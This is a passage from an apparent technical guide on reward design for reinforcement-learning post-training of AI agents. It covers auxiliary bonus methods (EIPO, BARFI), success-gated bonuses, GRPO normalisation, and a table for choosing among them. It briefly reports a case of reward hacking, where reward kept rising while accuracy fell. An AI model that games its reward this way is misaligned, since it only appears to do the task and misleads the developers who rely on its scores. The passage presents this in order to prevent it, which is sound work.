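α rises when the agent earns less task reward than the policy without the bonus, and falls when the agent earns more. A higher α gives the bonus less relative weight.

BARFI, which Dhawal Gupta, Yash Chandak and colleagues published in 2023, learns how to combine the task reward with the designer's auxiliary reward. An inner loop trains the agent on the mixture, and an outer loop then adjusts the mixture to raise the trained agent's task return, so a misleading auxiliary reward should lose its weight.

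Both methods evaluate a bonus by its effect on success, so they provide little guidance before the agent succeeds. If the booking agent never completes a booking, its task return is zero with any bonus. EIPO's condition then holds automatically, and BARFI's outer loop can't distinguish a helpful bonus from a harmful one. These methods are better at limiting a bonus once an agent has discovered some tasks than at choosing one that leads to the first discovery.

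A simpler rule is to give the bonus only after success, for example with a reward of success × (1 + bonus). In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends making rewards depend on correctness when an agent exploits a reward with several components. In one of the book's runs, reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Under this rule, a failed attempt can't outscore a success, whatever bonus it would have earned. The rule doesn't help the agent discover how to do the task, because when every attempt in a group fails, they all still score zero. When every attempt succeeds, only the bonuses differ, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales up those differences, as it would in failed groups without the rule. The agent then trains hard on whatever the bonus measures, such as brevity, with no failures in the group to show when it has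 gone too far. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this scaling.

### Choosing between them

The untrained agent's success rate on each task is the most useful thing to measure first, because it determines whether larger groups are practical. The next question is whether a program, a database or a reference solution can confirm partial progress.

| Situation | Choice |
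|---|---|
| The agent succeeds at least a few times in 100 attempts, and attempts are cheap | Outcome reward with larger groups, keeping the hardest tasks |
| Success is rarer, but hidden information can confirm partial progress | Dense reward for verified progress, then training on the outcome reward |
| The designer has only a learned model's scores for individual steps | Credit based on the worst step, with some verified answers |
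| Nothing can confirm progress, and failed attempts mostly repeat themselves | Small first-visit bonus in all-fail groups, tested against a shuffled version |
| The agent succeeds often, and the designer also wants short or cheap solutions | Bonus paid only after success, without dividing by the standard deviation |
| The agent has rare solutions that training is erasing | A pass@k objective, or stopping earlier |
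| Many tasks are impossible, or crashes count as failures | Repair the environment before changing the reward |
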